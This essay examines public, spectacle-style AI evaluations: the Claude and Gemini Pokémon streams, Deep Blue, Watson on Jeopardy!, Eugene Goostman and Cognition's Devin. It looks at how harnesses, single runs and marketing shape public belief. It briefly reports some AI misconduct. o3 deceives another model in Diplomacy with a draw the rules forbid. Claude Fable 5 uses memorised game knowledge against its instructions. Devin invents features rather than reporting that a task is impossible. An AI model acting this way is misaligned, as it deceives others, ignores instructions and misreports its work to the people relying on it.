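# Evaluations built as public spectacle and their influence on beliefs about AI

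## What a public AI evaluation is and what it can show

An AI evaluation tests what a system can do or how it behaves. Developers and regulators use evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to release, and companies use them to judge whether it could take over particular tasks, according to Carro and colleagues' *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025). Most evaluations take place inside companies, universities and government institutes, but some take place in front of an audience. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played the world champion Garry Kasparov before the world's press, and since then the public has watched AI systems compete on a quiz show, trade with real money and run shops. The organizers of such events usually have something to gain.

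### Basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Every system faces the same tasks, so researchers can compare scores, which they often publish as a public ranking called a leaderboard. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes benchmarking as the standard method of AI evaluation and warns against relying too much on leaderboards. Developers may tune a model to a popular test in ways that worsen its performance elsewhere, and scores can climb so high that further gains mean little.

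A score also needs a baseline, the result of a simple alternative such as a human, an index fund or pure chance. Pokémon, a series of role-playing games for children, has become a common test of AI. The player explores a large map, trains creatures to fight, and wins a badge by beating the "gym leader" in each of several towns. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on Pokémon Emerald. The fastest took about two hours and 24 minutes on average to beat the first gym leader, compared with one hour and 22 minutes for average human players and 18 minutes for a top speedrunner, someone who plays to finish as fast as possible.

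The language models behind chatbots cannot play such a game unaided. They take in text and images and produce text, so someone has to write a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, tools, memory and information about the game. In Karten and colleagues' test, the best models made essentially no progress without a harness. They wandered, repeated failed moves or got stuck in dialogue. Models of the same kind completed the whole route when they had a harness written for the game.

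Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, includes elicitation experiments among the steps of its guide to automated evaluation. Small oversights in a test's setup can worsen the results, and a tester who missed them would blame the model. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger qingze, describes an early run in which a limit on reply length cut the model off mid-reasoning 32 times, losing its move each time.

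### Tests built to be watched

An evaluation is a spectacle if its organiser designs it to draw an audience and gains from the attention. One example is a 2026 livestream in which Christian Mathiesen, who works at the software startup Frigade, showed an AI decision model called Jev playing Pokémon Red. On the stream's web page, Mathiesen's *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, a character from the game says that Jev "only knew where to go next because it had a guide". The page then advertises Frigade's own product, an assistant that guides people through software.

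Neither mark makes a result false. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 with a time-lapse video of the model finishing Pokémon FireRed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says that the model worked from screenshots alone, with no maps or navigation aids. The company published no code, cost or number of attempts, so qingze built a harness to match the description, choosing the harsher condition wherever a detail was missing. In that harness, Fable 5 won the first badge in 1,785 turns for $65.40. The run stopped well short of the end of the game, but the part it covered supported the company's claim. The two marks do affect which runs the public sees, because an organiser who wants an audience has reason to show the most striking run and leave out the dull ones.

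Spectacle evaluations come in four main forms. A demonstration video, like the Fable 5 time-lapse, shows a system completing a task. The video's maker chooses the task, decides how many tries to allow and controls the editing. A blog post on kuber.studio calls short, visual evaluations "demo-benchmarks". One well-known example is a request for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle. Anyone can see in seconds whether the bicycle has pedals, but AI companies also know the request and can prepare for it.

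Visitors to a voting site compare answers from AI systems and choose the one they prefer, and the site uses the votes to rank the systems. Chatbot Arena is the best-known example. In a contest, systems compete under the same rules until one wins. In a live deployment, the organiser gives an AI agent a real job, such as running a shop with real customers, and lets the public follow along. The Pokémon streams resemble live deployments because a run goes on in public for weeks and nobody knows how it will end.

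These formats give reporters a story with characters. Alex Duffy of the media company Every said in a 2025 talk, *Benchmarks Are Memes*, that he wanted to interest people outside AI, perhaps by "making benchmarks a spectator sport". He built a contest around the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate, form alliances and break them. In one game, OpenAI's model o3 persuaded Anthropic's Claude Opus to stop supporting the leader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, by proposing a four-way draw, which the rules don't allow. o3 went on to win. A viewer can retell that in a sentence, and a running count of captured territories shows who is ahead. Live deployments and trading contests add real money, so viewers can understand the score without explanation.

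Viewers also enjoy failures. An earlier Claude model, Opus 4.5, spent weeks inside one building in Pokémon Red because it kept ignoring a key card on the floor, and a fan wrote a song about it. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* (2026), a retrospective by a regular viewer, reports that other games would make better tests but have never drawn as much interest. People watch Pokémon because they know it from childhood, but its fame is also one reason it is a weaker test, since the internet is full of walkthroughs that the models were trained on.

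### From one event to a general belief

People who think more highly of AI after a public AI evaluation have often drawn several conclusions at once. They infer from a single success that the system can do the task reliably, then that it can do related tasks, and then that it is worth money. Each conclusion needs evidence that the previous one does not provide.

Even the claim that an AI system completed a task requires a complete record, a count of attempts and an account of any help. Downing (2026), in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, reported that Jev finished the game in under a week. The language model Claude Opus 5 reportedly coached it when it got stuck, so the win cannot be credited to Jev alone. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many attempts were made for the Fable 5 video, which would look the same whether it shows the only attempt or the one success in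 twenty.

An evaluation needs repeated runs to give a reliable result. Jacky Liang of OpenRouter, a company that sells access to AI models, ran a contest in which eleven models fought until one survived. Grok 4.1 Fast won 13 of 30 games, or 43% (Liang, 2026, *A Robot is Sprinting Towards You*). Equally good models would each have won about 9%, so the result is unlikely to be luck, but it is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from roughly 27% to 61%. Most spectacles offer far fewer trials, often only one, and single runs vary widely. In Karten and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the end of the same short route in under six and a half hours on one run and in almost 21 on another, with the harness unchanged.

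Repeating the same task does not show how a system would do on similar tasks outside the test. In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published a statistical method for estimating what it calls generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy across this wider set of tasks, along with the uncertainty of the estimate.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, has for years criticised the step from a system's performance on one task to claims about related abilities. He warned against confusing performance with competence in *Mistaking Performance For Competence* (2015), and again in MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017). Performance is what a system did on one occasion, while competence is what it can do reliably across similar tasks. A person's performance is a fair guide to their competence, and in a passage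 that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, Brooks says we use cues from how a person performs one task to estimate how they would do at another. People judge machines the same way, but Brooks writes on his own site that the estimate is then usually "wildly overinflated".

Pokémon offers a rough test of his point. In the logs of the FireRed run, qingze found that Fable 5 had written down an errand 141 turns before the game mentioned it. The model was using memorised knowledge of the game, although its instructions told it not to. So qingze, in *The Brave Wanderer* (2026), tested the same model and harness on a fan-made Pokémon game too recent and obscure for the model to have learned. In 2,000 turns the model got as far as a human would in 40 to 60 minutes, compared with two and a half to three hours in FireRed. It walked past a Pokémon Center, the building where players heal their creatures, and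 could not find it again when a quest sent it back there hours later. A person who had finished FireRed would hardly make that mistake. As qingze acknowledges, the comparison is limited because it rests on one run of each game and the fan-made game has harder mazes.

Karten and colleagues compared 16 models' results in Pokémon battles with their scores on standard benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.45, where 1 would mean that both tests put the models in the same order. They call battling "nearly orthogonal" to the usual tests, meaning almost unrelated. That description is somewhat too strong, because the most closely correlated benchmark reached 0.77, but a good score on one kind of task was still a poor guide to the other.

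Judging an AI system's commercial value requires another kind of evidence. Schwartz and colleagues point out that benchmarks can show how often a system answers accurately, but finding out whether AI assistants improve the quality of people's work requires studying them in use. Commercial value also depends on how much the system costs compared with the cheapest alternative. By qingze's rough estimate, a complete vision-only game would cost a few thousand dollars if the model kept up its early pace, which is doubtful because later stretches of the game are notoriously hard. A reader's comment on Bradshaw's *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon* (2025) notes that a conventional program with no language model finished Pokémon Red in one hour and 48 minutes in 2017. There is no market for finished games of Pokémon, so the streams bear on commercial value only if the skills carry over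 to paid work, which the streams cannot establish.

### Claude and Gemini play Pokémon

Anthropic promoted Pokémon as a test when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and its employee David Hershey ran a livestream of Claude playing. The stream inspired a software engineer known as Joel Z to start one for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. By April, Gemini had got nearly twice as far as Claude in about a third as many actions, and Google employees publicised its progress. Bradshaw compared the two set-ups and concluded that nobody could tell which model was better.

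| | Claude's stream | Gemini's stream |
|---|---|---|
| Run by | An Anthropic employee | An engineer unaffiliated with Google |
| Game | Pokémon Red | Pokémon Blue, nearly identical |
| Screen | Screenshot with a coordinate grid | Screenshot with more detailed text labels |
| Map | No text map | Text map of explored areas |
| Finding a route | Tool that walks to a chosen point on the screen | Second copy of Gemini that plans routes across explored areas |
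| Actions by April 2025 | About 215,000 | About 68,000 |

Both models read the game's pixelated screens badly, so the labels and the text map gave Gemini a substantial advantage. Joel Z was also still changing the harness during the run. On April 14 he added the route-planning copy of Gemini, which helped Gemini get through a maze it had previously failed to complete. He was open about all of this. His stream's information page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), asked viewers, "Please don't consider this a benchmark". One reader objected to Bradshaw that the project was obviously for fun and that nobody had called it a rigorous test. That was fair to Joel Z, but a chart of Gemini overtaking Claude encourages people to compare the models despite the disclaimer.

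Bradshaw estimated that a proper comparison would need at least ten full playthroughs, which might take a year, and by then there would be new models. *Research Notes* (2025) describes an experiment in which a friend of his tried models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on Hershey's basic harness. According to Bradshaw, the differences between Claude and Gemini looked subtle, and models from all three companies struggled to get out of the first room without a refined harness.

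Gemini finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red a year later, in May 2026. Hershey had changed Claude's harness again by then. He had added tools for zooming in on the screen and storing screenshots, allowed more button presses per turn, and removed some older aids, including a second copy of Claude that criticised the first. The retrospective on Claude's win attributes it mainly to better vision, on the grounds that previous models could not see the floor switches in the last cave. Another regular viewer disagreed, saying that Opus 4.6 had seen the switches and dismissed them as decoration. Even people who had watched for months could not settle whether the earlier failure was one of vision or of reasoning.

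By the second half of 2026, researchers had shifted their attention from whether models could finish the game to how quickly they could play it. *SpeedrunBench* (2026), published in October, counts the frames of game time a model uses to win the first badge in Pokémon Blue. Claude Opus 5 needed 160,021 frames, or about 45 minutes at the console's frame rate. GPT-5.6 Sol needed 283,474 and Grok 4.6 needed 477,140, while a fourth model, Kimi K3, never reached the badge. The human record is about 40,435 frames, or 11 minutes. Specialised systems have been faster than language models playing through a harness. In the 2025 competition that Karten and colleagues organised on Pokémon Emerald, the winning team used a language model to write a first set of scripts, then trained small neural networks on them. Its system beat the first gym leader in 40 minutes, less than half the time of the best entry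 that relied on a language model throughout.

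## Deep Blue, Watson and Eugene Goostman: staged contests from 1997 to 2014

The Pokémon streams ran for weeks, and their makers changed the set-up as they went. Three older contests between people and machines lasted hours or days, and their organisers agreed the main rules beforehand. Those rules largely determined what the results could show.

### Deep Blue against Kasparov, 1997

IBM built Deep Blue with roughly 500 special-purpose chips. The machine looked ahead through possible moves and replies, scored the resulting positions, and picked the move that led to the best one. By 1997 it could examine about 200 million positions a second. It had already played Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996, winning the first game but losing the match 4–2.

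Kasparov and Deep Blue played their six-game rematch in New York from 3 to 11 May 1997, for a prize fund of $1.1 million. The computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat describe it in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* as very good entertainment. Up to 500 people, most of whom had paid $25, watched on large screens in an auditorium while chess masters joked, explained the moves and tried to read Kasparov's face. IBM accredited more than 300 journalists. Kasparov won the first game and Deep Blue the second, and the next three were draws. Kasparov resigned the sixth after 19 moves, and Deep Blue won the match 3.5 to 2.5.

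The two sides had prepared on unequal terms. IBM's team could study hundreds of Kasparov's games, but he saw none that Deep Blue had played since Philadelphia. *Beyond Deep Blue* (Newborn, 2011), a history of computer chess, reports the team's reply that there were only practice games against the grandmasters it had hired. One of them, Joel Benjamin, had worked on the machine full time since August 1996. The grandmasters also helped with its opening book, a stored library of first moves, which the team kept changing during the match. The rules also let IBM alter the program between games. IBM's history page, *Deep Blue*, lists "methods to disguise the computer's strategy" among the improvements for the rematch.

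It is unclear how much this hurt Kasparov. Newborn thinks it hurt him less than he imagined, because most of Deep Blue's code had not changed since 1996. Schaeffer and Plaat blame his preparation, because he refused to believe that Deep Blue could play much better than commercial chess programs. A few recent games might have corrected that belief.

A six-game match also leaves a lot to chance. If two equally strong players draw half their games, as Kasparov and Deep Blue did in New York, one of them will still win a six-game match about 77% of the time. Over the two matches, Kasparov scored 6.5 points and Deep Blue 5.5, although the 1997 machine was the stronger version. Newborn concludes that by then the two were "essentially equal". Schaeffer and Plaat thought Kasparov had played the better chess but wasted his chances.

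Kasparov's most serious complaint concerned the second game. Deep Blue could have won material with its queen, but it played a quiet bishop move that left him with no counterplay, and he eventually resigned. Analysts then found that he could have drawn from the final position. Kasparov had judged the machine's competence from one performance, as he would have judged a person's, and he could not understand how it could find the bishop move and miss the draw. He suggested in public that a human player had stepped in. Schaeffer and Plaat instead explain both moves by how deeply Deep Blue searched. It spent about 15 minutes on the bishop move, five times its usual allowance, and searched deeply enough to find the problem with the queen move. The draw lay a few moves beyond its search, and Kasparov had missed it too.

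IBM initially refused to hand over Deep Blue's logs but later published them, and no evidence of cheating has emerged. Twenty years after the match, Kasparov wrote in his book *Deep Thinking*, as quoted by the forum user dkl in *Deep Blue*, "I was wrong and owe the Deep Blue team an apology". His objection to IBM being both opponent and sponsor has held up better. Schaeffer and Plaat did not doubt the officials' integrity, but they agreed that he had a point, because IBM was paying everyone at the match who was supposed to be impartial. They also noted that the arrangement had not bothered him in 1996, when he won.

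Reporters mostly presented the match as humanity against the machine. Newsweek put it on the cover as "The Brain's Last Stand". In the New York Times, Weber (1997) wrote in *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ* that Deep Blue had "unseated humanity, at least temporarily", as the best chess player on the planet. Schaeffer and Plaat complained that the press had created a technological monster out of a program that did one thing. They pointed out that Deep Blue had not shown it could beat the other leading grandmasters. IBM had offered Kasparov enough money for Deep Blue to skip the qualifying matches that a human challenger would have had to win.

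The publicity was large, but nobody measured its value well. IBM spent about $5 million on staging the match, according to Shenoy's newspaper report from that week, *Kasparov Lost To Ibms Deep Blue Supercomputer*. Schaeffer and Plaat give IBM's estimate of the free publicity as $500 million, but IBM's estimate also circulates as $50 million. Keene (1997), in *Blue funk*, a chess column in The Spectator, cites unnamed experts who put it at $200 million. None of these accounts explains how anyone arrived at the estimates, which differ by up to a factor of ten.

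The rise in IBM's share price is better documented, though its cause is unclear. Someone in the press room scribbled a note reading "Buy IBM Monday morning!", and on Monday the shares rose three dollars to a record $170.50, as The Irish Times' *IBM savours Deep Blue win* reported. That was a gain of just under 2%. Schaeffer and Plaat put the rise connected with the match at over $10. Yet the Wall Street Journal's *Big Blue returns from the deep as IBM shares revisit '87 record* (1997) treated the new high as the end of a long recovery from the company's near-collapse in the early 1990s. IBM reported record revenue for 1997 and a 38% rise in its share price over the year. The match may have added to a share price that was already climbing, but a few dollars' movement in the same week cannot show how much.

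Kasparov wanted a third match of ten games, with an independent organiser and the logs of ten earlier Deep Blue games in advance. IBM instead ended the project in September 1997. A spokeswoman said the company's scientists wanted to "move on to other grand challenges", according to a Reuters report quoted by the chess history page *Kasparov vs. IBM's Deep Blue*. Kasparov told the press that it looked like an investor's decision to "take your profits and run", according to Keene, who had bet that IBM would withdraw. Newborn suspects that IBM saw little to gain, since beating Kasparov again might have brought more bad publicity than good. Whatever the motive, an organiser who stops after a narrow win leaves the public with the most flattering record available, as does one who publishes only the best run.

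Later matches against other companies' programs answered the question that IBM left open. The programs ran on computers anyone could buy, and the human players got better terms. In 2002 the new champion, Vladimir Kramnik, practised for months against a frozen copy of Deep Fritz, then drew 4–4 with it. Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior in 2003. In 2006 Kramnik played Deep Fritz again, on a machine with two standard Intel processors that examined about eight million positions a second, 4% of Deep Blue's rate. He again had a copy to practise with, and the rules barred the programmers from changing anything during the match except parts of the opening book. Kramnik lost 4–2 without winning a game, although in one of his two defeats he failed to see that Deep Fritz could checkmate him on the next move.

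That was another six-game match, but by then the results consistently favored computers. In 2009 a program on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. According to ChessBase's *Komodo 8*, an article on the later engines, a good desktop program would beat Deep Blue "quite handily", and Kasparov told Layak (2017) that a free phone app was stronger than Deep Blue had ever been. Deep Blue never played again, so it remains uncertain whether it was better than Kasparov in May 1997. The broader claim, that computers had caught up with the best human players, was right, or at worst a few years early.

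Deep Blue's victory changed ideas about chess more than ideas about computers. Fortune (2018) reported a talk in which Kasparov recalled the old belief that the day a machine beat the strongest player "would be the dawn of artificial intelligence". After Deep Blue won, many people decided that chess needed only fast calculation. Researchers use the term "AI effect" for this tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The saying "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, is a popular version of the idea.

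AI researchers often complain that this moves the goalposts, and sometimes it does. With chess, though, people were largely right to revise their view. They had treated the game as a test of general intelligence because the humans who excelled at it had many other abilities, but Deep Blue excelled at it without any of them. Go, a board game with far more possible moves, then became the game that machines could not master, until Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top player Lee Sedol in 2016.

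### Watson on *Jeopardy!*, 2011

For its next public grand challenge, IBM chose the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The host reads a clue, three contestants race to press a buzzer, and the fastest gives an answer phrased as a question. In February 2011 the show broadcast a two-game match between IBM's question-answering system Watson and two of the show's most successful contestants, Ken Jennings, who had won 74 games in a row, and Brad Rutter. Watson had no internet connection. It searched a large store of text for possible answers, scored the evidence for each, and buzzed in only when the best answer scored high enough.

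Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600. Watson's most famous mistake came in the last round of the first game, when it answered "Toronto" to a clue about US cities.

Watson's margin of victory overstates how much more it knew than its opponents, because it also had an advantage on the buzzer. Contestants may press only when a light comes on after the host finishes reading the clue, and anyone who presses early is locked out for a fraction of a second. Watson received an electronic signal when the light came on and could press within about a hundredth of a second, far faster than a person can react to a light. As IBM pointed out, good players can beat a machine that waits for the signal by anticipating the end of the host's sentence, but nobody can time this perfectly dozens of times in a row, so Watson usually got to answer when all three contestants knew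 the answer.

In the final round of each game, all three contestants write down an answer to the same clue, so the buzzer isn't used. Jennings and Rutter got both of these clues right, and Watson got one. Two clues are far too few to rank the contestants, but a comparison in which everyone answered every clue would have been fairer.

The producers also left out clues that relied on pictures or sound, because Watson could neither see nor hear and received each clue as text. At one point it repeated a wrong answer Jennings had already given, because it couldn't hear him. These exclusions were reasonable for a test of question answering, and IBM was open about them. They matter more if the match is taken as a contest between a machine and a well-informed person, which is how most of the audience saw it. Jennings encouraged that view by adding a joke to his last answer, welcoming "our new computer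 overlords".

The day after the quiz's final broadcast, IBM announced a project with the speech-software company Nuance to apply Watson's technology to health care. Within a few years it was selling Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas tried to use Watson to build its own advisory system. A University of Texas audit found that the centre had spent more than $62 million on the project, which it shelved without using the system to treat patients.

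In 2018 the medical news site STAT obtained internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations by Watson for Oncology. According to the documents, the problem arose partly because the system was trained on a small number of invented patients. At one hospital group in India, however, its advice on breast cancer agreed with that of a panel of specialists in 93% of cases. But such advice adds little where specialists are already available, and agreement with them does not show that patients lived longer. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell most of its Watson health business to an investment firm.

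Watson's performance on *Jeopardy!* could not have predicted how it would perform in medicine. A *Jeopardy!* clue has one short correct answer, usually found in an encyclopedia, and decades of old shows gave IBM a huge supply of clues with known answers for training and testing. An oncologist works from incomplete notes, often chooses among several defensible treatments, and may wait years to learn whether the choice was right. IBM needed trials on patients to support its medical claims, but it began using Watson's fame to sell its products well before it had those trials.

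### Eugene Goostman and the Turing test, 2014

Alan Turing proposed his test in a 1950 paper. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. On 7 June 2014, the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death, Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading held a contest based on this test at the Royal Society in London. Thirty judges each had five-minute conversations with five programs, while also chatting with a human.

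A chatbot called Eugene Goostman won by convincing 33% of the judges that it was human. Its programmers had given it the character of a 13-year-old boy from Odesa with a pet guinea pig. One of them, Vladimir Veselov, described that age as "not too old to know everything and not too young to know nothing".

The persona suited the rules well. A judge who believed in the boy would forgive bad English, gaps in knowledge and abrupt changes of subject, all typical chatbot faults, and five minutes left little time to become suspicious. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson later asked the program how many legs a camel has. It suggested a number between two and four, perhaps three, and asked about his job. An interrogator who kept to simple questions like this could expose the program quickly, so the contest measured the judges' questioning as much as the chatbot's ability.

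The university announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time, and newspapers around the world repeated the claim. Some of the publicity called the chatbot a supercomputer. Warwick argued that this contest, unlike earlier ones, had not restricted the topics of conversation, and that it had independent verification and more simultaneous comparisons than any before it. Critics replied that other programs had already passed by his standard. One had fooled five of ten judges in 1991, and a version of the chatbot Cleverbot had won 59.3% of 1,334 votes at a festival in India in 2011.

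The 30% standard came from a misreading of Turing. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would "not have more than 70 per cent chance" of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Warwick turned this into a rule that a machine passes if it fools 30% of judges. Turing was forecasting the state of the technology in about 2000, and he did not say that a machine that fooled 30% of judges could think. He proposed a stricter comparison, asking whether the interrogator would go wrong as often with a machine in the game as when trying to tell a man from a woman.

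Even if 30% was a reasonable pass mark, the contest was too small to show that Eugene Goostman could reliably reach it. The program convinced about ten of 30 judges, so its true rate could have been anywhere from roughly 19% to 51%. When it scored 29% at a similar event in 2012, nobody announced a milestone.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a better test, published in 2025 as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a program at once for five minutes, then said which was the person, so a program that nobody could tell from a human would score 50%. As a baseline, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turns the user's statements into questions. Interrogators picked ELIZA as the human 23% of the time. Goostman's 33% was only 10 percentage points higher, although the two studies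 used different judges and procedures.

Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time, which was not clearly different from chance. Both models were told to play a shy young person who knew internet slang. Without that persona, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 only 36% of the time, so the choice of character still accounted for much of the success, as it had in 2014. The experiment is good evidence that a language model can pass for a human in a short chat. People still dispute whether such a model thinks, which is the question Turing hoped to replace with his test.

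### Why the claims fared differently

Deep Blue's match tested a narrow claim about chess, which outsiders could check by arranging more matches between strong programs and willing grandmasters. After enough of these, it hardly mattered that IBM's own contest had been short and its preparation one-sided. Watson's win at *Jeopardy!* was real, even with its advantage on the buzzer. IBM then used Watson's reputation to promote it in medicine, where success at the quiz was no guide to performance, and hospitals spent years and a good deal of money before this became clear. More contests like the one in London would have measured more precisely how many judges Eugene Goostman could fool, but they could not have shown that it passed Turing's test, because Turing had not set the pass mark.

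## Devin: a launch video and a benchmark score, 2024

The San Francisco startup Cognition introduced its coding agent Devin on 12 March 2024. A coding agent is a language model with tools that works through a programming task over many steps with little supervision. Devin had a code editor, a web browser and a command line for running software with typed instructions. The public could judge it only from the company's own videos and a benchmark score the company had measured itself, whereas Deep Blue and Watson had human opponents who could complain about the rules.

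Wu's launch post, *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (2024), included short videos of Devin building a website, fixing bugs in an open-source programming book and setting up the training of another AI model. Cognition (2024) added on X that Devin had passed engineering interviews from unnamed leading AI companies and "completed real jobs on Upwork", a site where clients hire freelancers. Most people could only join a waitlist, but some on X and Reddit still declared that software engineering was dead as a career, according to The Information's *When Does 'Fake It Till You Make It' Just Become 'Faking It'?* (2024).

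### What the SWE-bench score measured

The score was much easier to check than the videos, because Cognition published the code Devin had written for the test and the software that graded it. The test was SWE-bench, a benchmark that academic researchers had built from real repairs to open-source programs. Someone reports a bug or requests a feature, and a developer later submits a change that deals with it, along with at least one test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. The researchers collected 2,294 such cases from popular projects written in the programming language Python. Each task has four steps:

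1. The system receives the bug report and the project's code as it stood before the repair.
2. The system writes a change to the code.
3. The tester applies that change and adds the developer's tests, which the system has not seen.
4. The task counts as solved only if every test passes.

Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) describes a test in which Devin solved 79 of 570 tasks, or 13.86%, with up to 45 minutes for each and no human help. To save time, Cognition used a random sample of about a quarter of the benchmark's tasks. A sample of that size puts the score on the full benchmark between about 11% and 17%, so using a subset did little harm.

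The comparison with earlier systems was less sound. Cognition's announcement compared Devin's 13.86% with a previous best of 1.96%, from Anthropic's Claude 2. A separate search program had picked out files for Claude 2 that resembled the bug report, and Claude 2 could not run the change it wrote. Devin could explore the whole project, run the code, read the error messages and try again. In one task it followed a mistaken suggestion in the bug report, saw the tests fail and corrected the error. Almost three-quarters of its successes took more than ten minutes, so these retries probably mattered a great deal.

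Claude 2 scored 4.80% when researchers told it which files to edit, help that Devin did not get. Cognition acknowledged in its technical report that neither earlier figure is "strictly comparable" and used the higher one in its chart. But both figures were for a model without an agent's harness, so the comparison could not show that Devin was better than other agents. In April 2024 researchers at Princeton released SWE-agent, a free agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4 and solved about 12% of the full benchmark, which made Cognition's score more believable but its lead less impressive.

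Cognition also pointed out flaws in the benchmark. The projects were popular enough that Devin's underlying models had probably been trained on their code, although the earlier models probably had too. One hidden test required an error message with exact wording that nobody could have guessed from the bug report. When Cognition showed Devin the hidden tests, it solved 23 of 100 sampled tasks, partly because the tests showed what the developer wanted and made mistakes easier to find.

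Anyone who read past the comparison would have expected Devin to fail about six tasks in seven. The videos gave a very different impression.

### The Upwork job

One launch video supposedly showed Devin doing freelance work. Cognition said Devin could "make money taking on messy Upwork tasks", as quoted in ITPro's *The world's 'first AI software engineer' isn't living up to expectations*. The client in the video had found a code repository with AI models that detect road damage in pictures. In the job advertisement, the client asked for "detailed instructions" on running those models on a server rented from Amazon, and an estimate for the work.

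According to 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying*, Cognition gave Devin only the advertisement's first sentence, which said that the client wanted to use the models, and told it to figure out the rest. Devin wrote and debugged some code, ran a model and compiled a report on the results, but it did not write the instructions.

In April 2024 Carl Brown, a programmer with 35 years' experience who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, published a detailed check of the video. Brown found that some of the mistakes Devin was shown fixing were its own, in files it had created. The repository's instructions for running the models still worked with a small change. Brown did the job in 36 minutes, spending most of that time preparing a suitable machine and then running "literally two commands". Timestamps in the video suggested that Devin had worked for about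 six hours. Brown also noted that the video never showed a client paying.

Devin did not produce what the client had asked for, which anyone could see by comparing the job advertisement with the result. The client later posted a video making similar criticisms. The choice of job and the difference in speed were less serious problems. The words "road damage" were visible in the Upwork search box, so Cognition had probably looked for a suitable job instead of taking one at random, but 80 Level reasonably replied that companies normally choose good examples for promotional material. Six hours of unattended machine time could also cost less than half an hour of a programmer's time if the result were right.

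*Can Devin ai actually replace web developers?* (2024), a blog post from a firm that supplies human programmers, quotes Brown as conceding that "Devin can do some impressive things". Brown objected that Cognition had not been truthful about them.

Cognition had not replied to ITPro's request for comment when the outlet reported on Brown's criticisms in early 2025. The company's published advice to users was far more modest than its launch. It recommended starting with small jobs that users already knew how to do, telling Devin how to check its work, and splitting larger projects into pieces that would take less than three hours.

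### Answer.AI's trial

Outsiders could test Devin properly once Cognition put it on general sale in December 2024 for about $500 a month. An engineer at Liquid AI tried it on ten tasks that month and described the results in *Testing Devin* (2024). Devin fully completed the simplest task and partly completed another, at a total cost of $212.

Answer.AI, a research company whose staff regularly try out programming tools, ran a larger trial. Its report, *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025), lists 20 tasks with a verdict on each.

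| Kind of task | Successes | Inconclusive | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a new project | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Research | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Analysing existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing an existing project | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 14 |

In early tests, Devin successfully copied data from a note-taking program into a spreadsheet, guiding the user through the necessary settings, and used instructions typed on a phone to build a tool for checking the past positions of Jupiter and Saturn. It later failed at tasks that looked similar, and the testers could not predict which ones it would complete. Devin spent more than a day trying to set up several applications in a way the hosting service did not allow, inventing features instead of reporting that the task was impossible. One tester spent several hours trying to get Devin to write a feature, then wrote it without Devin in about 90 minutes.

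The trial is good evidence that Devin was unreliable for this team, but it doesn't establish a general success rate. Even if the 20 tasks had been a random sample of programming work, three successes would be consistent with a true rate of about 5% to 36%. The testers instead chose tasks from their own work, and they judged the results themselves. Three of the five failed changes to existing projects involved nbdev, a specialised tool that Answer.AI uses heavily and that many programmers would have had to learn first. But the testers had given Devin plenty of documentation, and they sometimes judged it generously, counting a research task as a success although the sample code was partly wrong.

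Devin's 15% success rate in Answer.AI's tests was close to its SWE-bench score. The tasks were too different for the match to mean much, but the benchmark score had still been a better indication than the videos that Devin would often fail.

Some users found Devin worthwhile despite the failures. The Liquid AI engineer was still using it in April 2025 and had bought a personal subscription. Cognition had advertised Devin as an engineer, but *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) compares it to having three to five interns for each engineer, and notes that AI tools still failed when a task became slightly more complex. An intern who often fails can be useful if someone checks the work.

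### Funding before and after the checks

Investors put much more money into Cognition during these years. The table sets the reported valuations beside the main tests and announcements.

| Date | Devin | Funding and valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Not yet public | $21 million raised, at $350 million |
| March 2024 | Launch videos and SWE-bench score | Talks reported at up to $2 billion |
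| April 2024 | Brown's check of the Upwork video | $175 million raised, at $2 billion |
| January 2025 | Answer.AI's trial | |
| March 2025 | | New round at $4 billion |
| September 2025 | | New round at $10 billion |
| May 2026 | | $1 billion raised, at $26 billion |
| September 2026 | | $2 billion raised, at $48 billion |
| December 2026 | | Over $3 billion raised, at $78 billion |

These dates do not prove that the launch attracted the money or that investors ignored the criticism. Founders Fund, which led the April 2024 round, had backed Cognition before the public saw Devin. But the April valuation could hardly have been based on proven sales, because Devin did not go on general sale until eight months later.

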